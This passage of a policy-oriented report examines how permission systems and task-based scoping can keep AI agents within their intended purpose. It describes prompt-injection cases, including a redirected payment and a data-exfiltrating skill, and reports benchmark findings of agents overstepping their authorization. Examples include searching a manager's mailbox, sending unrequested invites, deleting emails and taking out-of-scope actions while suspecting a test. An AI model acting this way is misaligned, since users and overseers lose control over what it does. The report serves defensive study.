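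The list of tools and permissions cannot keep CVs out of the accounts mailbox. An applicant might use the wrong address, or the manager might forward 40 applications there. The agent is allowed to open attachments, write to the spreadsheet and email the accounts manager, so it can rank the applicants and deliver the result without making a forbidden call. Customers probably write to that mailbox about late payments, and the agent could use their messages to judge the creditworthiness of a self-employed customer, even though it has no access to customer accounts.

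Purpose labels on the data might not solve this. In the design by Byun and colleagues, an item inherits the label of whatever contains it. If the wholesaler labelled the accounts mailbox for accounting, a CV inside it would count as accounting data unless somebody labelled it separately.

A fixed list limits which resources an agent can use, so it enforces a purpose only as far as the company keeps data for different purposes in different places. The wholesaler can improve the separation by telling applicants to use another address. It could also have ordinary software extract the supplier, date, invoice number and amount from each attachment and pass only those fields to the model. If the spreadsheet then accepted only "matched" or "unmatched", the agent could do almost nothing with a CV. But it could no longer read a supplier's letter about a disputed charge, and the wholesaler would have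 turned a general agent into conventional invoice software. And if the agent accepts free text, an employee could still paste CVs into the conversation and ask it to rank them, which requires no tool.

Who controls the list also matters. The provider can set these limits when it supplies the agent, but a customer can often connect more tools. Surapani and colleagues recommend fresh approval whenever an agent gains a tool, because the agent can then do more even though its code hasn't changed. In the system Millstone and colleagues describe, the owner of the data sets the maximum access, and the rules for each agent can only reduce it. This protects the wholesaler's applicant database from a badly configured agent. It does not help a provider that has excluded recruitment, because the wholesaler owns the database and can open it to the agent.

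The provider could prevent this only with a restriction that its customers cannot remove. A removable restriction still has some legal value, because someone at the wholesaler would have to grant access to the applicant database. A record of that decision would be much better evidence of a deliberate change of purpose under Article 25 than one employee's request.

### Browsers and command lines

The invoice list works as well as it does because each tool has a narrow function. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with apps on an Android phone. An app's developer usually builds it for a fixed set of tasks and can request the permissions those tasks need. A general agent has no fixed set of tasks, and some of its tools are almost as general as the agent itself.

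A browser is one such tool. Many browser agents work through clicks and keystrokes, and Christodorescu and colleagues consider it nonsensical to write security rules at that level. The same click could open an invoice or reject an applicant, depending on what is on the screen. A command line is at least as broad, because an agent can use it to run existing programs and write new ones. If the invoice agent had an unrestricted command line, the rest of its allow-list would hardly matter, because the agent could read any file its user account can read.

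One response is to block dangerous commands. Madatha's system does this at every tier by checking commands for patterns from past attacks, such as downloading a script and running it immediately. Blocking is useful against known attacks but not for enforcing a purpose, because a command that sorts a list of applicants looks much like one that sorts a list of suppliers.

A better response is to limit what the broad tool can reach. A company can run the command line in a sandbox, an isolated environment with access only to certain files and network addresses. This puts the applicant database out of reach again. Surapani and colleagues caution that a sandbox can stop an agent from wiping a disk but cannot determine whether the user's task justifies sending an email or transferring a file.

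Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that checks the messages a browser sends to websites rather than the clicks that produce them, because a message that posts a comment has a much clearer meaning than a click. However, the approach needs information from the websites' developers, and nobody has yet worked out how to derive the right rules automatically from a user's request. A simpler rule that permits whole websites would achieve little if one of them is the company's online office suite, which contains its email, files and calendar.

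### Permissions that are harmless until they combine

A list can also fail when every entry on it is reasonable. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a personal assistant with access to a calendar, location data, email and contacts could infer relationships that none of these sources reveals alone. They consider limits on such combinations and enforcement while the agent is running to be the two main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

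The problem is harder to notice with several agents. Suppose the wholesaler has one agent that files applications in a shared folder with a short note on each, and another that reads the folder and books interviews. If there are 40 notes and three free slots, the second agent may choose who gets an interview. Someone who reviewed each agent's permissions separately would see only filing and scheduling. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the two agents would be assessed together if they had a combined purpose.

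Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to search for such combinations before a company puts its agents to work. The method has four main steps:

1. The company arranges its resources in a tree of divisions and departments. The distance between two actions is 2<sup>−(2D+1)</sup>, where D is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both resources. A multiplier between 1 and 2 increases the distance for sensitive resources.
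2. One agent has a link to another if it can write something that the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. The link counts only if their relevant actions are far enough apart to reach a threshold that the company sets.
3. Each agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach through these links.
4. The company looks for dangerous patterns, such as an agent that can influence the approval of its own request.

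In one of Parisel's examples, an agent in the finance division requests the release of a resource and writes evidence to a review queue. A second agent reads the evidence and decides whether to release the resource. Their most distant actions are in finance and engineering, which belong to the same unit one level below the top of the tree. With a multiplier of 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 2<sup>−3</sup>, or about 0.22, which just reaches the threshold. Each agent's own reach is well below the example's limit of 0.5. A review of each agent's permissions would miss that the first agent can influence the decision on its own request.

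Parisel's company is invented, and the paper does not test the method on a real one. The method needs an accurate map of the company and ignores the order in which agents act. It also measures how far apart resources are in the organisation, which is a problem for controlling purpose. The wholesaler's applications folder and interview calendar probably belong to the same small office, so the distance between them could be too short to count, even though the two agents together would be choosing whom to interview.

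### Skills that bring excessive access

Agents can also pick up unexpected behaviour from skills, which are add-on packages of written instructions, often with scripts, for a particular kind of work. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called "deep-work", which records periods of concentrated work and charts them. When a user asks for the chart, the skill also tells the agent to collect network settings and traces of past commands, and to send the report to an outside Telegram account.

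SkillScope is a tool for finding such excesses. It maps the actions in a skill's instructions and code, generates tasks that a user might request, and runs the skill with and without each suspicious action. An action is excessive if the user's request does not authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. The same action can therefore be acceptable for one request and excessive for another. For example, sending a report to an outside address is acceptable if the user asked for that, but excessive if the user only wanted a summary on screen.

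Wu and colleagues applied the tool to 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and found excessive actions in 6,590 of them, or just under 10 percent. These actions occurred in 7,033 of the 16,743 tasks the tool generated, although those tasks are not a sample of what people ask agents to do. The researchers checked a sample of the skills by hand and confirmed about 94 percent of the findings. In 5,541 of the skills, at least some of the excess came from the written instructions, so a company that inspected only the code would have missed at least part of the problem in most of the affected skills.

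The researchers also used SkillScope to rewrite skills so that excessive actions run only when a request calls for them. This reduced such actions by 88.56 percent in their tests, and the agents still completed every legitimate task. However, the repair is weaker than an outside check because it puts the conditions in the skill's instructions and relies on the agent's model to determine whether they are met.

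An allow-list that approves a skill by name also approves every instruction in it. Checking each call is safer. The invoice agent could not send the "deep-work" report to Telegram, because its list permits only email to one person as a way of sending messages. But if an invoice skill also included an instruction to note which suppliers seemed to be in financial trouble, the agent could write those judgements in the reconciliation sheet using only permitted calls.

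## Can permissions be cut to fit each task?

The wholesaler's allow-list has to cover everything the agent does in a month, so most of its permissions are unnecessary at any moment. While the agent matches invoices, it can also draft payments that nobody has asked for. Task-based scoping replaces the standing list with permissions for one task at a time. Companies rarely do this for employees, because somebody would have to change each person's access several times a day. But an agent's task usually arrives as text, and Noyan (2026) argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that software can read that text and set the permissions almost instantly.

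### From a request to a set of permissions

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Software reads the user's request before the agent opens any emails, files or websites.
2. From the request, it derives the smallest set of permissions that will complete the task, if possible with limits on recipients, amounts or files.
3. It grants only those permissions, and a check outside the agent's model compares every tool call with them.
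4. When the task ends or runs out of time, it withdraws them.

The order of the first two steps protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read. For example, an email might tell the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If that email helped determine the agent's permissions, the attacker could in effect set them. Task-based systems therefore start from information they treat as trusted. This always includes the user's request and sometimes facts the developer vouches for, such as the company's own email addresses.

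In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) give the example of an agent that only has to summarise an email and so doesn't need tools that send, forward or delete messages. Their system hides such tools until the task requires one and a trusted step, such as the user confirming the recipient, has authorised it. The protection collapsed when the researchers let injected text forge that confirmation.

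Withdrawing permissions at the end of each task stops them from accumulating, as they can with access scopes. Noyan suggests going further by creating a new agent for each task, giving it only the credentials it needs, and deleting it afterwards.

### Who or what writes the rule

Deriving the permissions is the hard part. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) used permitted actions and resources that were specified by hand for each task in its experiments. That makes for a clean test, but no office could have a person write rules for every request.

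Most designs use a language model to fit permissions to each task. Examples are Conseca, described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) and *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026). *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAuth, in which each online service works out for itself which calls to expect. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) instead requires whoever starts a session to declare its intent in advance.

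| System | Who or what writes the rule | Basis for the rule | If the agent needs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | A language model, with optional approval by the user | The request and context the developer trusts | The agent receives the reason for the refusal and can try something else |
| Progent | A language model, which can revise the rule during the task | The request, then also the results of tool calls | Narrower rules apply at once, wider ones need approval |
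| PAuth | A language model at each service involved | The task text, which the user signs | The service asks the user about that exact call |
| ToolFence | A language model isolated from outside content | The request and vetted tool descriptions | A second isolated model reviews the missing permission |
| Bounded Agents | Whoever starts the session | The declared intent itself | The system refuses the call or, in milder settings, only flags it |

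Conseca writes a short reason next to each rule so that a person can review it. In one example, Alice asks an agent to go through her unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The resulting policy lets the agent send email only from Alice's account, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting emails because the task does not involve deletion. The first two limits are useful, but the third is weak because the agent writes the subject line and can put "urgent" in any message.

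Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge two limits. A policy is only as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants and what the task requires. The model is also given only trusted information, so it cannot predict actions that depend on other content. For example, if Alice asks the agent to do whatever her manager's latest email requests, the model has to write the rules without reading that email.

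Progent deals with this second problem by revising the rule as the agent works. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The first rule allows only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account, so the language model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. A separate program then compares the old and new rules mathematically to check whether the new one allows any call that the old one did not. It does, so the change needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model can limit posts to that name, and this change takes effect automatically. If an injected instruction later leads the model to add a tool for sending email, that change also needs approval. In the researchers' tests, only 6 percent of updates widened the rule.

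PAuth is more exact because it fixes the values in a call as well as the tool. An ordinary OAuth permission lets an agent make transfers, but it cannot express "pay a quarter of my credit card balance from my bank account". Under PAuth, the user signs that sentence, and the bank uses it to work out the one payment to expect. The card company signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot alter it. If the balance is $1,200, the bank accepts a $300 payment to the card company, but if the agent tries to pay $301, the bank asks the user first.

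The declared intent in *Bounded Agents* contains an objective, the resources and types of action the session may use, and explicit prohibitions that override everything else. It can narrow the permissions an agent already has but never widen them. The agent's model does not help write it, which removes one source of error but leaves more work for people. For each domain in his tests, Muruaga had to classify the tools and choose keywords for interpreting intent.

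### A $100 payment under ToolFence

Li and colleagues illustrate their system with a payment that an attacker tries to redirect. A user asks an agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay, and the system handles the request as follows:

1. An isolated language model reads the request and a vetted list of tools. It writes a permission to use the payment tool once, with BillPay as the recipient and $100 as the amount.
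2. The agent starts work and reads a tool result in which an attacker has named a different recipient, Mallory. The system stores this name as data, and data can never create a permission.
3. The misled agent proposes to pay Mallory $100. The tool and the amount are correct, so a simple list of tools would let the payment through. ToolFence's monitor, which is ordinary code, compares the recipient with the permission and refuses.
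4. The agent receives the refusal, returns to the original task and proposes to pay BillPay $100. The monitor checks the tool, recipient, amount, stage of the task and number of uses left. Everything matches, so it reserves the single use and releases the payment.
5. A trusted receipt confirms the payment, which uses up the permission. If the agent proposes the same payment again, the monitor refuses it.

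If the payment verifiably fails, the agent gets its one use back. If nobody can tell whether the payment went through, the use stays reserved until someone checks, so the agent can't pay twice.

The user might instead ask the agent to pay whichever recipient is listed on a particular bill. The permission then specifies that bill as the only acceptable source for the recipient. The agent has to open the bill during the current session, and the monitor checks that the proposed recipient appears in it. An account number found only in an email would fail this check, even if the agent had read both the email and the bill.

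The system does not protect against a bad request from the user. In one experiment it wrongly allowed five calls, all in one task where the user's request described the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord". The monitor can establish that the user named an account but not whether the user should have named it, which Li and colleagues regard as an inherent limit of checking where a value came from.

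### A test on 600 office tasks

Noyan provides the most direct evidence on how well software can fit permissions to office work. The experiment uses 600 written tasks from an invented company, TechCorp, with six departments: engineering, data and analytics, security, customer success, finance, and legal and compliance. Each task is labeled with the permissions it needs, from a set of 15 that includes reading a database and sending email outside the company. Noyan weights each permission 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, so an agent with all 15 has a total exposure of 31 points.

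The system grants a permission only if three layers all allow it. The first is a fixed limit for each department. The second is a classifier, a small language model that Noyan trained on 500 of the tasks to predict which permissions a task needs. The third is a set of rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending data to a website. Noyan tested the system on the remaining 100 tasks.

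The department limits alone removed 27.9 percent of the weighted exposure. Adding the classifier raised that to 84.4 percent, and the combination rules added nothing further. These figures are relative to an agent that has every permission all the time, a baseline that makes any kind of limit look more effective. Compared with agents that already had department limits, the classifier still removed a large share of the remaining exposure, 78.3 percent.

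These percentages also count permissions that the system should not have removed. A system that granted nothing would score 100 percent and complete no tasks that required a permission. At the recommended setting, the classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 percent of tasks. With the department limits, this rose to 23 percent. Before the experiment, Noyan had set two requirements for use in a real company: a rate under 10 percent and a minimum level of precision. No setting met both.

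### Why over-granting and under-granting trade off

For each permission, the classifier estimates how confident it is that the task needs it. The system grants the permission if that confidence reaches a threshold, which Noyan usually set higher for riskier permissions. Raising the thresholds removes more unnecessary permissions, but also more of the necessary ones about which the classifier was unsure. Noyan compared the classifier with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Anthropic released in October 2025:

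| Threshold for high, medium and low risk | Noyan's classifier: excess risk points per task | Noyan's classifier: tasks missing a permission | Haiku 4.5: excess risk points per task | Haiku 4.5: tasks missing a permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.42 | 27% | 0.67 | 22% |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 (recommended) | 0.53 | 21% | 0.91 | 14% |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.72 | 18% | 1.26 | 11% |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.97 | 16% | 2.88 | 10% |

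An unnecessary permission does no harm until an attacker or a faulty agent uses it, so the user may never notice it, whereas a missing permission stops the work immediately. Noyan prefers to err towards missing permissions because an attacker cannot exploit them, but an office where one task in five stalls would soon be under pressure to lower the thresholds or restore permanent access.

A better classifier would solve only part of the problem, because some permissions are too coarse. Permission to read a database accounted for about a third of the excess risk. It covers a harmless table of product codes as well as a table of salaries, and no threshold can separate the two. Noyan recommends splitting this permission by how sensitive the data are. In one trial, using a fixed rule for the decision on external email reduced the share of tasks missing a permission from 21 to 18 percent and also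 improved precision. The remaining missing permissions were spread almost evenly over twelve types, so there was no similar fix.

Another remedy is to let the agent ask for more permissions during the task. Li and colleagues tested removing this option, using the model Llama 3.3 70B and a benchmark that includes attacks through stored memory. The share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 44.3 to 35.8 percent, which was lower than with no protection at all. Attacks succeeded about as rarely with the option as without it. The first version of a rule is evidently often too narrow, and reviewed additions can fix this with little loss of security.

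PAuth relies partly on users to word their tasks precisely. Using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, Sharma and colleagues ran 100 tasks in their original wording, and 71 went through without any questions to the user. Most of the others were too vague or referred to instructions in another document. One asked the agent to add a new colleague to the "necessary channels" without naming them. After the researchers added the missing details, all 100 tasks went through. The system also stopped all 634 calls that did not belong to the tasks. These results are impressive for precise requests, but people often use an agent to avoid having to specify everything.

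Noyan's figures may not apply fully to a real company. A language model generated the tasks, although independent experts agreed closely with the labels. With only 100 test tasks, sampling error means the true rate of missing permissions could be anywhere from about 14 to 30 percent, which is still above the 10 percent limit. The training and test tasks came from the same six departments, so the classifier may have memorised what each department usually does. None of the six handles recruitment. Noyan alone designed the architecture, wrote the combination rules and ran the evaluation. All the tasks were legitimate, so the experiment did not test how the classifier would respond to someone trying to obtain extra permissions.

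### Results on a shared benchmark

AgentDojo is a widely used set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. Shi and colleagues tested Progent on it, using the August 2024 version of GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the rules. Attacks succeeded 39.9 percent of the time without Progent and 1.0 percent with it, and the agent remained about as useful as before. To simulate a careless user, they had Progent automatically approve every change that widened the rules. With the first rule left unchanged, 2.5 percent of attacks succeeded.

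Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with Qwen3-max, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 21.2 percent to zero. When there was no attack, the agent completed 64.3 percent of tasks with ToolFence and 66.3 percent without it. Under attack, it completed 62.1 percent with ToolFence and 55.2 percent without it, because fewer attacks diverted it. ToolFence was much less effective on AgentLAB, a benchmark whose attackers spread their instructions over many records in a long task. Attacks on that benchmark succeeded 76.3 percent of the time without ToolFence and still succeeded 29.4 percent of the time with it, partly because the reviewing model sometimes approved permissions that were too broad.

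The models, attacks and test conditions differ, so the figures do not show which system is better. Both agents are also well behind the models on sale in December 2026. The code that checks calls should work equally well with a newer agent, and a newer model would probably write better rules.

Usefulness fell more in Muruaga's tests on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of tasks the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points under strict enforcement and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve sensitive actions. In a separate test, Muruaga inserted the attacker's calls directly, as if the attacker had taken over the model. The system blocked every attempt to send data or money to an outsider, but 18 attacks of other kinds succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker's action was the same type as the declared task. If the task involved writing to a calendar, for example,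 the system could not detect an unwanted calendar entry.

All these results concern attackers who try to turn an agent against its user, and Shi and colleagues explicitly assume that the user's request is benign. The more common problem for intended purpose is an honest employee who asks for something the provider has excluded, which AgentDojo does not measure.

### When the request itself is outside the purpose

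If the wholesaler's manager types "rank the 40 applicants for the bookkeeper job and email me the best five", a good task-based system would let the agent read the applications folder, write one spreadsheet and send one email to the manager. It would deny access to the ledger, the payment tool and everyone else's email address, and would withdraw all the permissions afterwards. None of these permissions would exceed what the task needs, but the agent would still be doing work that its provider excluded.

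None of the five methods of writing rules would prevent this by itself. Conseca, Progent and ToolFence would derive suitable permissions from the manager's request. PAuth would treat the manager's signature as authorisation. In Muruaga's system, the manager could declare ranking applicants as the session's intent, provided the agent's overall permissions covered it. The wholesaler's fixed allow-list would at least have kept the agent out of the applications folder. Task-based scoping used alone can therefore weaken control over purpose, because it grants whatever access the request requires.

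The system needs an outer limit that no request can change. Sharma and colleagues make a related distinction between access control, which sets general boundaries, and authorisation, which covers one task. If a company caps an agent's payments at $500 and a user tells the agent to pay $100, the agent may not pay $499 just because the cap allows it. It is just as important for intended purpose that a clear instruction to pay $600 does not override the cap, and that a clear instruction to rank applicants does not override an exclusion of recruitment. Surapani and colleagues point out that users can request actions that the organisation operating the agent prohibits.

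Several of these systems already have a place for such a limit. Noyan's design has a department limit, and Muruaga's has an overall scope that the declared intent can only narrow. Progent's arrangement is the most suitable. People write its "generic policies" by hand, and a rule for a particular task cannot override what they forbid. The policies can also be ranked, so a provider could put its exclusions first, the employer could add its own restrictions, and the user's request would apply only within what both allowed. As with an allow-list, this works only if the customer cannot remove the provider's layer.

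But these outer limits apply to tools, data and types of action, so they have the same gaps as a fixed allow-list, which cannot keep CVs out of the accounts mailbox. Shi and colleagues' tests of Progent allowed non-sensitive reading tools in every task, and these are almost all an agent needs to rank applicants. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies and do not cover text output, such as a ranking in the agent's reply.

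Outer limits can also block legitimate work. Noyan tested the combination rules without the classifier, as if an attacker had bypassed it. The rules reduced the weighted exposure in three departments by 11.5 to 13.6 percent, but blocked 6 to 31 percent of those departments' legitimate tasks. The worst case was data and analytics, where 28 of 90 tasks needed access to websites. The rules removed that access because the department's agents were also allowed to read uploaded files, even though none of the 28 tasks involved reading them. Noyan expects that checking combinations only when an agent uses them would avoid nearly all of these failures, but has not tested this.

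To exclude recruitment wherever the CVs are, the outer limit would have to forbid the task itself. Software would need to recognise from the request that someone wants to rank applicants, and refuse before deriving any permissions. That is fairly easy with the manager's wording but harder with "Who looks strongest?", and "get the bookkeeper vacancy sorted by Friday" does not mention choosing anyone. With Progent, an agent given the bookkeeper request might start with access to the vacancy notice and later ask to open the applications. The manager, who wants the vacancy filled, would probably be the person approving that change. Neither Noyan's paper nor any of the papers on these five systems tests a list of forbidden tasks.

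Task-based scoping could still make a change of use easier to detect. Unlike a plain log of tool calls, its records can include the request that the system derived the permissions from. Noyan's design includes a mode that records tasks for later review instead of blocking them. If the wholesaler kept such a record, anyone checking how its staff used the agent would find the manager's own words telling it to rank the applicants.

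## Do agents stay within the task when their permissions allow more?

An agent's permissions rarely match its task exactly. The wholesaler's allow-list covers a month of work, and even permissions that software sets for each task can be too broad. Where permissions allow more than the task needs, only the model's own behaviour keeps the agent to its task.

### What counts as authorization drift

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, study agents that go too far while trying to do what the user wants. They define an authorization boundary as the set of operations an agent may perform for a particular request. It has four parts:

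- the data the agent may access
- the tools it may use
- the scope of the task, including whom its actions may affect
- the time for which it may keep information or continue to act

To apply the definition, an assessor gives each action in a run a score of 1 if it crosses any part of the boundary and 0 if it doesn't, then adds up the scores. The agent has drifted if the total is above zero and the crossing came from its own pursuit of the user's goal, with no attacker involved. A single needless lookup therefore counts as drift, just as six unauthorized emails would.

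In the researchers' main example, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email to a contact. The agent already has the contact record, which is all it needs, but it also looks through private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox for details that might improve the draft. The email may well be better as a result, but nobody authorized the search.

The boundary in this example is unwritten. Cao and colleagues derive most boundaries from professional norms and the environment's policies, so reasonable people could disagree about some of them. Their categories of violation include using data for a purpose incompatible with the task, which data-protection law calls a breach of purpose limitation, and taking a risky step that a careful professional would confirm first.

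An agent can drift from its task while staying within its declared purpose. If it searches the wholesaler's manager's mailbox, it has drifted, but it is still writing correspondence, which may be what its provider sells it for. If the manager tells it to rank 40 applicants, it leaves its declared purpose without drifting, because the manager asked for the ranking. It does both if the manager asks it to clear the week's email and it ranks the applicants it finds there.

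### A permitted route and a tempting shortcut

The researchers built a benchmark of 648 tasks in seven domains, including office productivity, finance and IT. Each task has a permitted route that is enough to complete it, as well as unauthorized actions that look useful. Ordinary information that the tools return, not instructions, makes these actions tempting.

In one task, the agent must create a poll for a planning meeting, provide the link, close the poll after four votes and report the winning time. This requires only three tool calls. When the agent closes the poll, the service returns a field indicating that a calendar invitation is recommended. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task in all four runs, but in two it also sent invitations in the user's name. In the run that Cao and colleagues examine in detail, it listed the invitations among its completed work and offered to post the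 result to Slack. The largest Qwen model completed the task in all four runs without taking any unauthorized action.

Across 13 models and 25,207 runs, the models that completed more tasks generally drifted from the task more often. The six that completed over 90 percent of tasks drifted in 43 to 61 percent of runs. The three Llama models completed between 27 and 63 percent of tasks and drifted in fewer than 17 percent of runs. The most common kind of drift was collecting too much data, which usually happened fairly early in a run. Agents tended to expand the task later. Office productivity had the highest drift rate of the seven domains, at 49.5 percent across all models.

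Most of this drift was avoidable. The researchers analysed 644 tasks with eight models, and 86.18 percent of the tasks had at least one clean success, meaning a run that completed the task without drifting. Of the remaining 89 tasks, 54 were never completed by any model, and the other 35 were completed only with drift. On the average task, though, only about a third of runs were clean successes.

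### Why success and compliance must be counted together

The results for three of the models show how misleading either measure can be alone:

| Model | Completed the task | Drifted | Completed without drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

For every 1,000 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task in 923. It drifted in 571, meaning it took at least one action the user had not authorized. It completed the task without drifting in 399. A company that measured only completion would therefore count 923 successes, although more than half of them (524) involved unauthorized actions.

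Measuring only drift would be just as misleading, because Llama 4 Maverick would look like the safest choice. It rarely drifted, but it failed to complete almost three-quarters of its tasks. Ministral 3 14B had the highest share of clean successes of all 13 models, although it completed fewer tasks than Sonnet.

The same problem affects attempts to reduce drift. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran with software that separates planning from execution, its drift rate fell from 61 to 8 percent, but its completion rate also fell, from 93 to 24 percent. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from the agent completing fewer tasks.

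Capability does not make drift inevitable, though. A much larger Qwen model completed almost exactly the same share of tasks as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B but drifted in 43 percent of runs, compared with 61 percent for the smaller model.

### How much the benchmark can show

Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents drift in ordinary use. In the selection process, a task passed the automatic check only if agents drifted in at least two of eight trial runs. If a task failed, a language model revised it, for example by making a hint more suggestive, and people reviewed the tasks that still failed after three rounds. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the two models in these trials, had the highest drift rate in the results. The selection may have inflated its rate in particular.

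Some tasks also have design faults. A human annotator checked 20 tasks and found that the permitted route met the feasibility criteria in only 14. Twelve passed all five parts of the audit. These checks were stricter than asking whether any model could finish cleanly, which helps explain why the figure is lower than 86 percent, but a sample of 20 is too small for a precise estimate. The scoring could also undercount violations, because it catches only those the designers listed in advance.

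The results are also limited by the models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Qwen 3.6 models are well behind the best agents on sale in December 2026, for which the benchmark has no published results.

### What newer models do

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In their opening example, a user called Emily asks which of her emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list but has already archived and deleted some of them. The emails were all unimportant, so a test that checked only for harm would not detect that the agent had done more than she asked.

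The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. The rate depended on the model, the surrounding software and the amount of reasoning. It ranged from 10.5 percent for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 percent for one of GLM 5.3. The capable models in Cao and colleagues' tests had higher rates, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

Task completion and overreach were uncorrelated this time, but this is only weak evidence against the earlier pattern because three of the four models completed about 95 percent of tasks and so hardly differed in capability. Overreach was about as common at high reasoning effort (19.1 percent) as at low effort (19.3 percent).

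In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5 percent of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6 percent when an attacker had planted instructions, so good defences against prompt injection do not guarantee that an agent will keep to its task. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. This is a correlation, so consulting the user may not have caused the difference. The simulated user also refused every proposal outside the task, whereas the wholesaler's manager, in a hurry to fill a vacancy, might approve them.

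The wording of a request also affects whether agents stay within the task. *OverAct* (2026) measures how often agents access more information than a request strictly requires. Seven models did so, and the rate rose sharply as requests became less specific. An instruction such as "get the bookkeeper vacancy sorted by Friday" is therefore risky even if the manager doesn't intend to let the agent choose candidates.

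GPT-6 Astra appears to be much better at staying within its task. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond an authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. In its safety documentation for Astra, OpenAI also reports significantly fewer unauthorized transactions and other harmful actions in realistic browsing and office settings.

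In other tests, however, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, often saw Astra take out-of-scope actions without permission in simulated environments, according to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports the institute's caveat that Astra frequently considered whether its environment was simulated, so it might act differently in a real one. But in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before going out of scope. OpenAI monitors Astra for signs that it is acting outside the user's instructions, but warns that the monitor can miss them.

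New models do not always improve on earlier ones. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model accepts claims of authorization it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. An agent built on the newer model may therefore be more likely to comply when an employee says "HR has approved this."

### How well written limits work

The simplest response to drift is to tell the agent where to stop. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured the effect with pairs of coding tasks that were identical except for a paragraph stating what the user had authorized. They ran 76 pairs in Claude Code with three different models:

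| Model in Claude Code | Overstepped with the written limit | Overstepped without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

A clear statement of authority evidently can make a large difference, but the researchers picked these tasks by hand and consider the result an upper bound. In their broader set of 500 tasks, which also varied the style of the request, the files and other features, the effect for GLM-4.6 fell from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points.

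The product around the model mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 percent of the broader set when run in Claude Code, but in 1.1 percent when run in OpenHands, a coding agent that asks before it continues. OpenHands also completed a slightly larger share of tasks on average, so its caution in this test did not come from doing less work. *SNARE* (2026), a related benchmark with scenarios designed to elicit overstepping, found it in 19.51 percent of harmless coding tasks across four products, including these two.

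These tasks had a permitted solution. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeBench*, tested what happens when there isn't one. They work for dreadnode, a security company, and built 30 simulated security tests in which a client limits what the agent may do. The agent can reach the stated objective only by violating that limit, so the right response is to stop without reaching it. Eight models attempted every task under three conditions, three times each:

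- with no limit, to measure what the model was capable of
- with the limit in a short, casual message
- with the same limit in a formal brief that listed what was in and out of scope

When given a limit, models complied in between 34.4 percent of runs (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 86.7 percent (Trinity Large Thinking). Trinity's result is weaker evidence of restraint because it reached the objective in only 12.2 percent of runs without a limit. Claude Opus 4.8 is a better example. It reached the objective in 81.1 percent of runs without a limit, compared with 71.1 percent for Sonnet 4.6, yet it complied with the limit about twice as often as Sonnet, in 70.0 percent of runs.

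Across all eight models, violation rates under the formal and casual wordings differed by only 0.4 percentage points. Opus 4.8 violated the casual limit 11.1 points more often than the formal one, but several other models violated the formal limit more often, and 30 tasks are too few to establish an effect for any single model.

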